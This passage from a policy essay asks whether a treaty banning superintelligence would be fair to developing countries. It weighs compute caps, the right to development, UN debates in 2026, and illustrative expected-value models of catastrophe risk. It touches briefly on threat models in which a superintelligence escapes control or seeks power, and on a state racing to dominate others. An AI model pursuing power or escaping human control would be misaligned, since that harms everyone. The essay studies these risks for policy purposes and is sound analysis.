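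The amount of compute would change a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the shares stayed the same, the 10 units elsewhere would become 156 in three years. Under the 5% cap, the same states would have 26 even if all the growth went to them. So a ban with the most generous allocation would give these states a larger share of a far smaller total. A health ministry that wants to run diagnostic software would care about the amount, while a foreign ministry worried about American or Chinese power would care more about the share.

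The gap in model ability is different because anyone can download an open model. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. They scored 8 points lower, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber abilities and about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and that faults in that service could make the models look worse than they are.

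None of these measurements suggests that the lag is about to disappear. Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025, slightly less than in its 2026 estimate, but the difference is too small to establish a trend. A country that is always four months behind falls further behind in ability if the frontier starts to move faster, just as the distance between the two cars doubles if they stay a minute apart but double their speed.

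A ban that stopped everyone at once would turn the four-month lag into a permanent difference of about 8 points. People who only want to use AI might find that tolerable, because the open models would stay available and be nearly as good as the closed ones. The open models might even become easier to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. But part of that progress comes from training better small models, which a strict limit on research and training would slow. Countries that want to build their own models would face the much larger gap between the legal limit and the existing models.

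This route also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. The best open model in Epoch's comparison is Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. If Moonshot and its rivals kept their best models closed, the gap for everyone else would widen quickly, with or without a ban.

### Would AI spread income or concentrate it?

For most of the past 50 years, poorer countries as a group have been catching up, partly because copying a technology is usually cheaper than inventing it. UNDP thinks AI could reverse this, because AI helps most where people already have good internet connections, skills and computing power, and poor countries start with little of each. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told reporters that AI is "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between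 rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says that the gaps can grow without strong policy action.

There is evidence on the other side. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* also describes "Small AI", modest applications that don't need a frontier model, as promising. Cai and Guan, citing the Stanford survey, report that developers outside the United States and Europe now contribute more to projects on the software-sharing site GitHub than Europeans do, and almost as much as Americans.

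But traffic data shows only that people use ChatGPT, not that they earn more as a result. The evidence is also weakest for the poorest countries, where hardly anyone uses AI yet. It seems quite possible that AI will help Vietnam catch up with South Korea while Malawi falls further behind both. An average for the "Global South" wouldn't show that split between developing countries.

A ban would affect the gap mainly by giving countries time. If the best legal AI stopped improving, a country where 5% of people use it could spend ten years connecting villages and training nurses without the technology moving on. The time would do little for a country that couldn't pay for either. Rich countries could also make better use of existing AI in those ten years, and they have more money to do it.

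The gap also depends on who owns the models. A Brazilian firm that subscribes to ChatGPT sends money to California, and a ban would protect OpenAI from new competitors with better models, so OpenAI might raise its prices. Open models would limit the increase, because a customer who can run a nearly equal model on rented chips won't pay much extra for the closed one. If the treaty also made rented chips scarce, open models would do less to hold prices down.

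### When each gap would narrow, hold or widen

The table gives the conditions for each gap, taking the share of the world's compute as the measure of computing capacity.

| Gap | A ban narrows it if | A ban holds it if | A ban widens it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ability | Leaders stop at a ceiling and others may keep training and doing research below it | Training and research stop everywhere on the same day | Owners close models that others now use, or leaders keep improving theirs by means the treaty misses |
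| Computing capacity | Most growth, or some replacement chips, go to states with few chips | Owners replace what they lose, and growth follows existing holdings | Leaders replace and add chips while others cannot get permission or pay |
| Use of AI | Existing models stay available, and poorer countries gain power, connections and skills faster than rich ones | Access and skills grow at the same rate everywhere | Scarce chips push up prices, or suppliers cut off countries outside the treaty |
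| Income | Poorer countries gain more from legal AI, relative to their size, than rich ones | Legal AI raises incomes by about the same percentage everywhere | Owners of the best existing models charge high prices, or AI replaces work that poorer countries sell abroad |

The MIRI draft comes close to the middle column for the first two gaps. Its Council could still narrow the gap in computing capacity by reserving the permitted growth for countries with few chips, without raising the total allowed worldwide. The gaps in use and income would depend far more on electricity, schools and prices than on the text of any ban.

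## Does a ban violate a right to development?

A government whose country is far behind in AI may object to a ban even if the ban would leave it no poorer, because it may think it has a right to catch up. Poorer countries have made similar objections to trade rules and climate treaties. The best-known defences of such a right come from those older disputes, so anyone who uses them against a ban on superintelligence has to adapt them. A careful version of the argument goes like this:

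1. Every people is entitled to develop, and other states have a duty to help remove obstacles to its development.
2. AI is becoming one of the main means of development, and more capable AI would probably be a more powerful one.
3. A people that can only buy AI from abroad depends on the sellers' prices and goodwill, so the entitlement has to include taking part in making it.
4. The leading states became strong in AI by training ever larger models, with hardly any limit on their size.
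5. A ban would close this route to everyone else while the leading states kept what they had gained by it.
6. It is wrong to close a route to development after using it oneself, even with a rule that applies to all.

Someone who accepts all six steps can still believe that a ban would make the world safer. They object that the leading states would get that safety partly by sacrificing other people's chances to develop.

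### What the sources can support

The right to development comes from the *Declaration on the Right to Development*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986. Article 1 entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. The preamble adds that equal opportunity for development belongs to nations as well as individuals.

The Declaration is not legally binding, as the law professor Surya Subedi explains in *Declaration on the Right to Development*. In the General Assembly, 146 states voted for it and eight abstained, including Britain, West Germany and Japan. Only the United States, which now has most of the world's AI chips, voted against. It restated its opposition at the Rio conference in 1992 but joined the consensus a year later, when the World Conference on Human Rights recognised the right. Scholars and governments still disagree about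 what the right requires. Subedi reads it as belonging mainly to individuals, with most of the duties falling on their own government, though it can also be read as letting states make claims on each other. Malawi could make a respectable argument from the Declaration in a negotiation, but it could not bring a case to court under it.

The right to development has more legal force in Africa. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, guarantees it, and the African Commission upheld it in a case brought by the Endorois people against Kenya, which had evicted them to create a game reserve. But that case was a community's claim against its own government, and the Charter does not bind the United States or China. In January 2020, the UN Human Rights Council published a draft convention that would make the right binding on states that ratified it.

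Few governments would dispute that AI is a means of development. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), the World Bank reported in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade if they quickly fixed their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. But fixing those gaps doesn't require superintelligence, and the forecast gives no reason to think a country must build its own frontier models to benefit.

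The best legal support for a right to take part in making technology is Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), which recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The Covenant, in force since 1976, is a treaty that binds the states that have ratified it. China has ratified it, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue that Article 15 and the Covenant's general duty of international cooperation make closing the AI divide a duty rather than charity.

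The complaint about closing a route after using it comes from economic history and has no legal force. In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Chang (2002) argued that almost all of today's rich countries built up their industries with tariffs and subsidies, then pressed poorer countries to manage without them. Britain protected its manufacturers heavily from 1721 until about 1860. The United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, which left its firms free to copy foreign inventions. The title comes from Friedrich List, a 19th-century German economist who compared Britain's preaching of free trade to kicking away the ladder it had climbed.

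### A right to take part and a right to build

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, holds in *General comment No. 25* (2020) that Article 15 gives everyone a right to take part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction, not just to receive medicines and machines that other people have invented. The committee also warns that advising poor states to concentrate only on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power between countries. Its comments don't bind governments, but they carry weight as the views of the treaty's own experts.

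That warning applies closely to the MIRI draft, which would restrict research on general-purpose models but allow applied work. A country that had never done general-purpose research would be limited to applications, and would depend for everything else on models that other countries trained before the treaty.

A right to take part in science doesn't include a right to build any particular thing. A chemist in Accra has a right to do chemistry, and the ban on chemical weapons doesn't infringe it. A researcher in Nairobi could still work on nearly all of AI under a ban that covered only superintelligence.

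The committee accepts limits on the right if they are set by law, promote the general welfare, and leave the core of the right intact. If several measures would achieve the aim, a government must choose the least restrictive one. Limits on the content of research need an especially strong justification. The committee also wants states to make agreements against the gravest technological risks, and includes autonomous weapons that use AI among its examples.

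If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, a ban on superintelligence alone would meet these conditions fairly easily. The MIRI draft would meet them less easily, because it would also stop the Nairobi company from training a model much weaker than ones people in California already use. Scher and colleagues want a low limit on training partly because better methods could make even a small training run dangerous. But their draft also restricts research so that methods stop improving. If those restrictions worked, the case for such a low limit would weaken, and a poorer state could reasonably ask the parties to raise it.

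Such a state could also cite the committee's conditions for measures that reverse progress on a right. These measures should last only as long as necessary, reduce any inequality they might cause, and not fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people. The committee also wants international agreements to help developing countries build the capacity to take part in science. A treaty that lasts indefinitely and obliges nobody to share anything would have trouble meeting these standards.

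### A ladder that nobody has climbed

A ban on superintelligence alone would block only a technology that no state has reached. The United States would still be far ahead of Kenya, but it would not have gained that lead by using the banned technology, so a charge of hypocrisy would fail.

The MIRI draft would also cap training compute far below what American companies have already used for models such as Grok 4, so Chang's complaint fits well here. India made a similar objection to the nuclear test ban, which came after the nuclear powers had run the tests they needed.

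Critics of Chang's history have raised objections that are also relevant to AI. In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin (2004) objected that Chang showed that high tariffs and strong growth occurred together, but not that the tariffs caused the growth. The United States also had high literacy, widespread land ownership, a stable government and a large internal market. Chang looked only at countries that became rich, which Irwin compared to finding that some long-lived people smoked without checking how many smokers died young.

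The same doubt applies to frontier AI. The United States was rich long before anyone trained a frontier model, and it may build such models because it is rich. Irwin also cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that the United States overtook Britain in income per person in the late 19th century largely by raising productivity in services rather than manufacturing. This doesn't prove anything about AI, but it makes it more plausible that a country could gain more from using AI well in its banks and hospitals than from training its own models.

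Irwin's other main objection counts against a ban. He argued that trade rules leave developing countries plenty of room for tariffs and subsidies, and that many countries chose to give them up because they had worked badly. A strict AI treaty would leave no such room. Indonesia would lose nothing if it thought training a frontier model was a waste of money, but it would not be allowed to train one if it decided otherwise.

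Superintelligence could also do more harm to other countries than tariffs do. When South Korea protected its industries, foreign exporters lost some sales, but if a South Korean company built a superintelligence that nobody could control, it might kill people abroad.

### A right to endanger everyone?

The Declaration gives the right to development to every person and every people, so it is hard to see how one people's right could include risking the lives of all the others. Article 9, in the United Nations' *Development is a human right*, doesn't quite settle the matter. It denies any state a right to acts "aimed at" violating human rights, but a government that built superintelligence to cure diseases would not be aiming at anyone's death. Most people who want a ban are worried about recklessness, which the clause does not cover.

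The UN committee's comment on science addresses recklessness more directly by adopting the precautionary principle, under which governments should act to avoid unacceptable harm even before scientists are certain of it. Unacceptable harm includes harm to human life and harm that is serious and irreversible. The committee applies the principle more readily to the use of scientific results than to research. That distinction is hard to draw for superintelligence, because a company might create the danger during its research, before it sold anything.

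The Declaration itself also supports arms control. Article 7 treats disarmament under international control as a condition for development, and asks states to use the resources it frees for development, especially in developing countries. The drafters had missiles in mind, but if the principle carries over to AI, it supports both a ban and spending some of the money saved on poorer countries.

So the danger defeats a claim to build superintelligence, but only while the danger lasts. If scientists learned to build it safely, the permanent prohibition that Sanders and Casar propose would lose this justification, and a country where people were still dying of curable poverty would have a strong complaint. The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids that problem by making its ban conditional on safety, but it also requires public consent, so a poor country could still be left waiting for the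 public in richer countries to agree.

Some people use the development argument to support a ban. One signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence* reasoned that whichever country built superintelligence first would prevent any other from following, by force if necessary. That country could restrict other countries' ability to invent, whereas the nuclear powers restricted their weapons. The United States or China might therefore be building a "perpetual technological cage" for the rest of humanity. On this view, the race would block other countries' development far more thoroughly than any treaty. The signatory did not rule out superintelligence forever, and might have accepted some risk if everyone were going to benefit.

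This argument assumes that a superintelligence would obey its owner, which many people who want a ban doubt. But if it obeyed nobody, poorer countries would be no better off. The argument would fail if the owner shared the technology, or if others could copy it within months, as they have copied frontier models so far. It also counts against some bans, such as one run by two governments that could lift it for their own companies alone, because other countries could still end up powerless.

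### Subsistence and luxury

The dangers of superintelligence are no reason to keep a clinic from using a model that reads X-rays. Climate philosophers have faced a similar problem, because a limit on emissions restricts a family's cooking fire as well as a millionaire's yacht.

Henry Shue, an Oxford philosopher, gave the best-known answer in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Subsistence emissions are those people need to secure the basic necessities of life, and luxury emissions go beyond what a minimally adequate life requires. PTRG (2017), an Edinburgh research group that hosted a talk by Shue that year, reports that he considers it morally unacceptable to ask poor people to sacrifice subsistence emissions so that affluent people can keep their luxury ones. In a later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue explains that he devised the distinction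 in 1992 to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels. Under a market in emission permits, richer buyers might have priced them out of energy.

Under this distinction, a model that reads X-rays would count as subsistence and superintelligence as luxury, since nobody needs superintelligence to get a vaccine or a school. A fair treaty would then protect subsistence uses of AI below the threshold before anything else. Much of the AI below the threshold would still count as luxury, such as a model that makes holiday videos.

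The danger of being priced out also applies to AI chips. Suppose a rural health service rents 10 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each, which costs about $175,000 a year. A treaty then caps chip production, and advertisers in rich countries bid the price up to $6. The health service would now need about $526,000 a year to rent the same chips, and its old budget covers only three. Although everyone obeys the same cap, the clinics lose most of their computing power so that the advertisers can keep theirs. This outcome is wrong under Shue's principle, and the treaty could prevent it by reserving some chips for basic services.

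The comparison with emissions works less well for superintelligence itself, because a treaty can give each person a subsistence allowance of emissions but not of superintelligence. Rich people also produce luxury emissions already, whereas no one has a superintelligence yet, so an equal ban on building one would not make the poor give it up while the rich kept theirs.

The word "luxury" may also be wrong. A safe superintelligence might find a cure for a disease that no existing treatment helps, and a patient with that disease would hardly call the cure a luxury. What counts as subsistence depends on the alternatives. Someone who can cook on cheap solar power no longer needs to burn charcoal, and Shue's later article shifts the distinction from emissions to energy because clean energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel. The basic interest of the poor was always in cooked food and warm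 rooms, not in emitting carbon. Similarly, people have a basic interest in being cured or taught, but they have a claim to a particular kind of AI only if nothing safer would meet that interest. Existing medicines, bed nets and more nurses would do a great deal against malaria. Today's AI might help researchers working on an incurable cancer, but no one can promise that it will be enough.

In his 1993 article, Shue also asks what background distribution of wealth would allow countries to bargain fairly over a treaty. This question is even more relevant to the MIRI draft than the distinction between subsistence and luxury, because a country that could lose access to AI chips by refusing to sign is in a poor position to insist on its right to develop.

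### What developing countries asked for in 2026

In July 2026, governments and other groups met for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, set out their demands in a *Joint statement* (2026). They argued that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because poorer countries supply its labour, minerals, land and water without the power to shape it. They wanted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities applied to AI, and investment in public computing power for the world. They also favoured strict limits on companies' conduct and resource extraction, but superintelligence was not among their five headline demands.

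At a conference in Shanghai that month, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, came closer to the objection that a ban would stop poorer countries too early. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said, as Chen (2026) reports in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. He said countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities AI offers. Enkhbayar no longer speaks for his government and was discussing AI rules in general, so although a critic of a ban could make the same argument, his remark is not evidence that Mongolia opposes one.

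The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi in September. Their declaration called for wider access to AI resources and stronger safeguards, according to an opinion article in ITWeb (2026), a South African technology publication. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. The article argued that the aim of regulation "should not be to slow innovation", and many people in countries that hope to catch up worry that it will. BRICS can't simply represent states without frontier AI, because China is one of the two leaders.

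Later that month, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). South Korea's president announced a global AI hub to help with issues such as health and food security.

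At the Security Council's session on AI, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of other people's technology, and that they should not merely receive standards they had no adequate part in shaping. Her words could equally support an objection to a ban that two powers wrote by themselves or to a race that two powers run by themselves.

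Middle powers spoke in similar terms. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models. UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026) also reports his proposal that countries pool their money to build a shared, advanced open-source model, so that none would become a "vassal" of a major power. He said France intended to take part in the race to build frontier AI. A strict cap on training would disappoint France more than Belize, which has no such plans.

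The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went furthest towards slowing AI down. He called for "responsible pacing" and for developing countries to share in the benefits, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Other nations wanted to make sure the race between the United States and China did not leave them behind, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. In *Statement*, a response from the institute behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, Aguirre (2026) wrote in his headline that world leaders had called to "rein in" the superintelligence race. But he welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, all of which a government can support without supporting a ban.

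Press reports of the September debates include no statement by a developing country's government for or against a ban on superintelligence. Many delegations discussed AI, so one may have raised the subject without press coverage. Mottley did not mention a ban when she defended each country's freedom to build AI at the Bridgetown summit in November. Countries with frontier laboratories refused strict limits most clearly. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the British government turned down Sobel's bill.

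A ban that denied these governments access or a voice would therefore give them more to object to, but their demands for both don't show whether they would accept a ban.

| What governments and campaigners asked for | Under a ban on superintelligence alone | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| A part in building AI | Countries may build anything below the threshold | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10²² |
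| More computing power of their own | No limit on chips | The Council could cap the world's output of chips |
| A say in the rules | Depends on who writes the ban and who can lift it | Countries outside the Council may recommend changes but not vote on them |
| A share of AI's benefits | No duty to share | No duty to share |

Congo and Belize could accept a high threshold without giving up any of these demands, as long as they helped set it. The MIRI draft as it stands would conflict with the first three. Effoduh and colleagues propose data centres near renewable energy, a mix of public and private finance, gradual access to computing power, wider use of open models, and seats for poorer countries in the bodies that set technical standards. A treaty could allow all of this and still forbid superintelligence, so much of the conflict is avoidable.

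## Who gains and who loses if superintelligence is not built?

A treaty that bans superintelligence but lets Belize and Congo build any ordinary AI they like could still leave their people worse off, if a superintelligence would have done them more good than harm. Some people think an equal ban would benefit countries without frontier AI, because they share the danger of superintelligence and can expect little of the reward. Others think poor or ill people would lose the most from a ban, because they most need what a superintelligence might invent.

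### Sharing the danger but not the reward

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believes they are risking. Someone in Malawi is more like a sailor on the ship below the bridge than a passenger, because the sailor might die in the crash but wouldn't save the five minutes.

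If superintelligence caused human extinction, people in Malawi would die along with people in California, but if it went well, its benefits might not reach Malawi. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect rich countries and China to capture most of the benefits of AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. Many poorer countries depend on selling cheap labour, which foreign companies would no longer need if they automated the work. These countries also have weaker institutions and more armed conflict, so Abungu and colleagues expect them to suffer more than richer countries from AI-assisted warfare and dictatorship.

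Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that if AI systems decide who gets credit, insurance and contracts, they will favour people with digital records. A market trader without records would be refused a loan, and would then have no loan history to show the next time she applied. They consider it most plausible that AI will enrich people who are already well off, including elites in poor countries, while others gradually lose their place in the economy.

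The research group Forethought is more hopeful in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*. Companies that produce a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of its value, and competition between AI companies could push prices down. Most of the factories, workers and other things that make AI useful are outside the United States, so most of the gains could be too. But those gains could go mainly to countries like Germany and Japan, and little might reach Malawi. A stronger reason for hope is that even a small share could be worth a lot. Malawi might receive a thousandth of the money from a new malaria vaccine and still gain more from it than California, because Malawi has far more malaria.

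Häggström's other complaint is about consent. He wants well-informed voters to decide democratically, though he doesn't think every person should have a veto, since that would stop almost any large project. In a 2026 essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so they would fall far short of a majority even if everyone in both countries agreed.

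A ban also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies waiting for a cure that superintelligence might have found. Häggström's supporters could reasonably answer that a ban leaves her with a danger she already faced, while superintelligence would add a new one, but she would still lose the chance of a cure.

### People who cannot wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

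His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

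Launching later might be safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years for someone with 40 years left to live and about seven for someone with 30.

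Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose, more to gain and less time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks it still favours the rich. Even so, the two people in the example differ by only about two years. Both would accept a ban lasting most of a decade but would lose badly under a permanent one.

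Bostrom leaves aside which countries would gain most, but the fairness of a ban depends heavily on this. Suppose a person in Malawi has only a 10% chance of getting a life-extending treatment and otherwise lives as long as she would have anyway. If the treatment would add 1,400 years to her life, she should still accept a risk of death of up to 77%. If it would add 20 years, the limit drops to about 5%. So when access is very unequal, the argument for accepting a high risk holds only if the treatment extends life by a very long time.

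Bostrom's simplest test also can't be used to judge whether a launch is fair between countries, because it averages over everyone. In a footnote, he says the risk can be read as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. A launch certain to kill everyone outside the United States and China would then pass the test, because the survivors' 1,400-year lives would outweigh the deaths. He does not endorse such a launch, and elsewhere in the paper he considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off.

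In his reply, Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent and ignores future generations. He also doubts that most people would risk everyone's life to greatly extend their own. Bostrom set out to study only the interests of people alive today. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered, and he regards it as one part of a more complicated view.

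Another objection is that a superintelligence would help many people in poor countries only if its inventions reached places that existing medicines have not. It might make treatment cheap enough to reach them, but the promised benefit would then depend on delivering treatments as well as discovering them.

### An example in units of welfare

Much of this disagreement is about how much each country would gain or lose. The following example uses invented units of welfare. Each state loses 100 units in a catastrophe. Success gives a leading state 100 and another state 10, and a permanent ban gives both 0. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the other state's expected gain from building is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*. This is positive only if *p* is below 10/110, or about 9%. For the leading state, the limit is 100/200, or 50%.

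More generally, if a state gains *G* from success, gains *B* from a ban and loses *L* in a catastrophe, building superintelligence is better for it than a ban when the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is below (*G* − *B*)/(*G* + *L*).

| State | Success brings | Ban brings | Building beats a ban if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Other state | 10 | 0 | about 9% |
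| Other state, with benefit-sharing under the ban | 10 | 5 | about 4.5% |
| Other state, credibly promised a larger share of success | 40 | 0 | about 29% |
| Other state, with both | 40 | 5 | 25% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the leading state should want to build superintelligence and the other state should want a ban, even though they agree on all the facts. The other state has more reason to support the ban if it comes with benefit-sharing, and less reason if that state is promised a share of the gains from superintelligence.

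Real states wouldn't know these numbers. If the other state thought success was equally likely to bring it 2 units or 18, it would still expect 10 on average, so its limit would not change. If Forethought is right that most of the gains would spread abroad, 10 may be far too low.

The losses might not be equal either. On Bostrom's view that poor people have less to lose, a catastrophe would be a smaller loss for the other state. If it lost 40 units instead of 100, its limit would rise to 20%. Many people will find this view hard to accept, because it counts a poor person's death as a smaller loss. But a catastrophe that didn't kill everyone might do more damage in countries with weak hospitals and governments. If the other state lost 200 units, its limit would fall below 5%.

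The example also counts every unit of welfare equally. Suppose we count each unit in the other state three times because its people are poorer. Its own limit stays at 9%, since its losses triple along with its gains, but the limit for the world can change. In a world with one leader and nine other states, building has positive total value if the risk is below 16%. If welfare in the nine poorer states counts triple, that limit falls to about 12%.

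Giving priority to the poor makes a ban look better in this example, while Bostrom finds that it favours an earlier launch. The results differ because the poor gain at least as much as everyone else in his models but much less here. Anyone who cares most about the worst off therefore needs to know how much of the benefit would reach them.

### A ban that ends

A ban that can be lifted, like the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, delays success instead of ruling it out, and this can change which option each state prefers. Suppose the risk is 20% today, and ten years of research would reduce it to 5%. Suppose also that the delay reduces each state's gain from success by a tenth, because some people die before it arrives.

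| Choice | Leader expects | Other state expects |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | −12 |
| Wait ten years, then build at 5% risk | 80.5 | 3.55 |
| Wait ten years, then build at 20% risk | 52 | −12.8 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

If the research succeeds, both states do best by waiting. Even if the delay reduced the other state's gain by a fifth instead of a tenth, that state could still expect 2.6. If the research fails, the leader will want to build anyway, and the other state will want the ban to continue. The example doesn't include the chance that someone cheats during the ban. A ban that pushed research into secret laboratories could leave both states with less than the amounts given here.

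*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a general rule that another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes more risk from later development than people face during that month. The paper's basic model assumes that a company resumes development exactly where it would have been. In reality, the company may have more computing power by then and move faster, so a temporary ban that let chips accumulate could lose some of the safety it gained.

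Temporary bans can also become permanent. Bostrom worries that people who are neither old nor ill will always prefer to wait a little longer, and that a strict worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. He advises developing superintelligence quickly and pausing briefly before release, when researchers could test the actual system. The MIRI draft would stop development much earlier, and it admits that this would mean forgoing useful AI.

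### How likely is a catastrophe?

Scher and colleagues write that many people put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and cite several collections of expert opinion. At 10%, the other state in the example would lose 1 unit on average by building, while the leader would gain 80. The other state breaks even at a risk just below 10%, so a slightly lower estimate could turn its loss into a gain.

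The 10% figure may also be too low for this purpose, because it is a forecast about AI in general and already includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it, and all the danger comes from it, then building it carries a 20% risk.

Individual estimates of the risk differ widely. Häggström currently puts it in double digits. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be global suicide, so no state could gain from it. They concede that a state might gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. At those odds, even the other state in the example would gain 4.5 units by building.

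People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction because advanced AI might protect people from other dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept even more.

Some writers think the arguments that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe are too weak to support a ban. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a leading argument that advanced AI would try to take power from people. It adds that if such doubts are justified, problems such as poverty and global health may deserve relatively more attention. On this view, a ban would deprive poor countries of a useful technology and distract from more urgent problems. Fearon, another sceptic,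 asks how anyone can define something that is supposed to be beyond human imagination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were once hard to imagine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This comparison shows that an unfamiliar danger can be real, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe from superintelligence is likely.

A government without frontier AI doesn't have to settle this dispute before deciding whether to support a ban. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and the risk is 95%, and a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and it is 1%. Her overall estimate is 10.4%, just above the 9% limit, so she should prefer a ban even though she thinks the sceptics are probably right. Her counterpart in the leading state could hold the same beliefs and still want to build superintelligence.

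### Compared with what?

In the example, the other state gains 10 units from success, but its gain would depend on how someone builds superintelligence and what they do with it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers a race without international coordination, in which the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI does most AI research and could eventually let it overpower every other country. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a strategy for weaker countries in such a race, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". A weaker country could ally with a superpower and hope that the superpower respected its sovereignty after winning. It would also have to hope that its ally could control the superintelligence it built.

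The next table shows how a permanent ban would affect the other state under three baselines. The probabilities and gains are again invented.

| Without a ban | Chance of catastrophe | Success brings the other state | It can expect | The ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several states race with little control | 40% | 10 | −34 | Saves it 34 |
| One state wins the race and dominates the others | 10% | −20 | −28 | Saves it 28 |
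| Developers build superintelligence safely and share it | 1% | 40 | 38.6 | Costs it 38.6 |

The ban leaves the state better off in the first two cases and worse off in the third. To judge whether it harms the state, we should compare it with what would probably happen otherwise, not with the best possible outcome. If the only alternatives were the uncontrolled race and the safe, shared version, a ban would harm the state on average only if the safe, shared version had a probability above about 47%. That probability seems optimistic at present, because no leading state has made a binding promise to share superintelligence.

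Poor countries may be entitled to a share of the gains from superintelligence whether or not anyone plans to give them one. If so, their complaint is against the leading states for refusing to share, and it would be just as strong without a ban.

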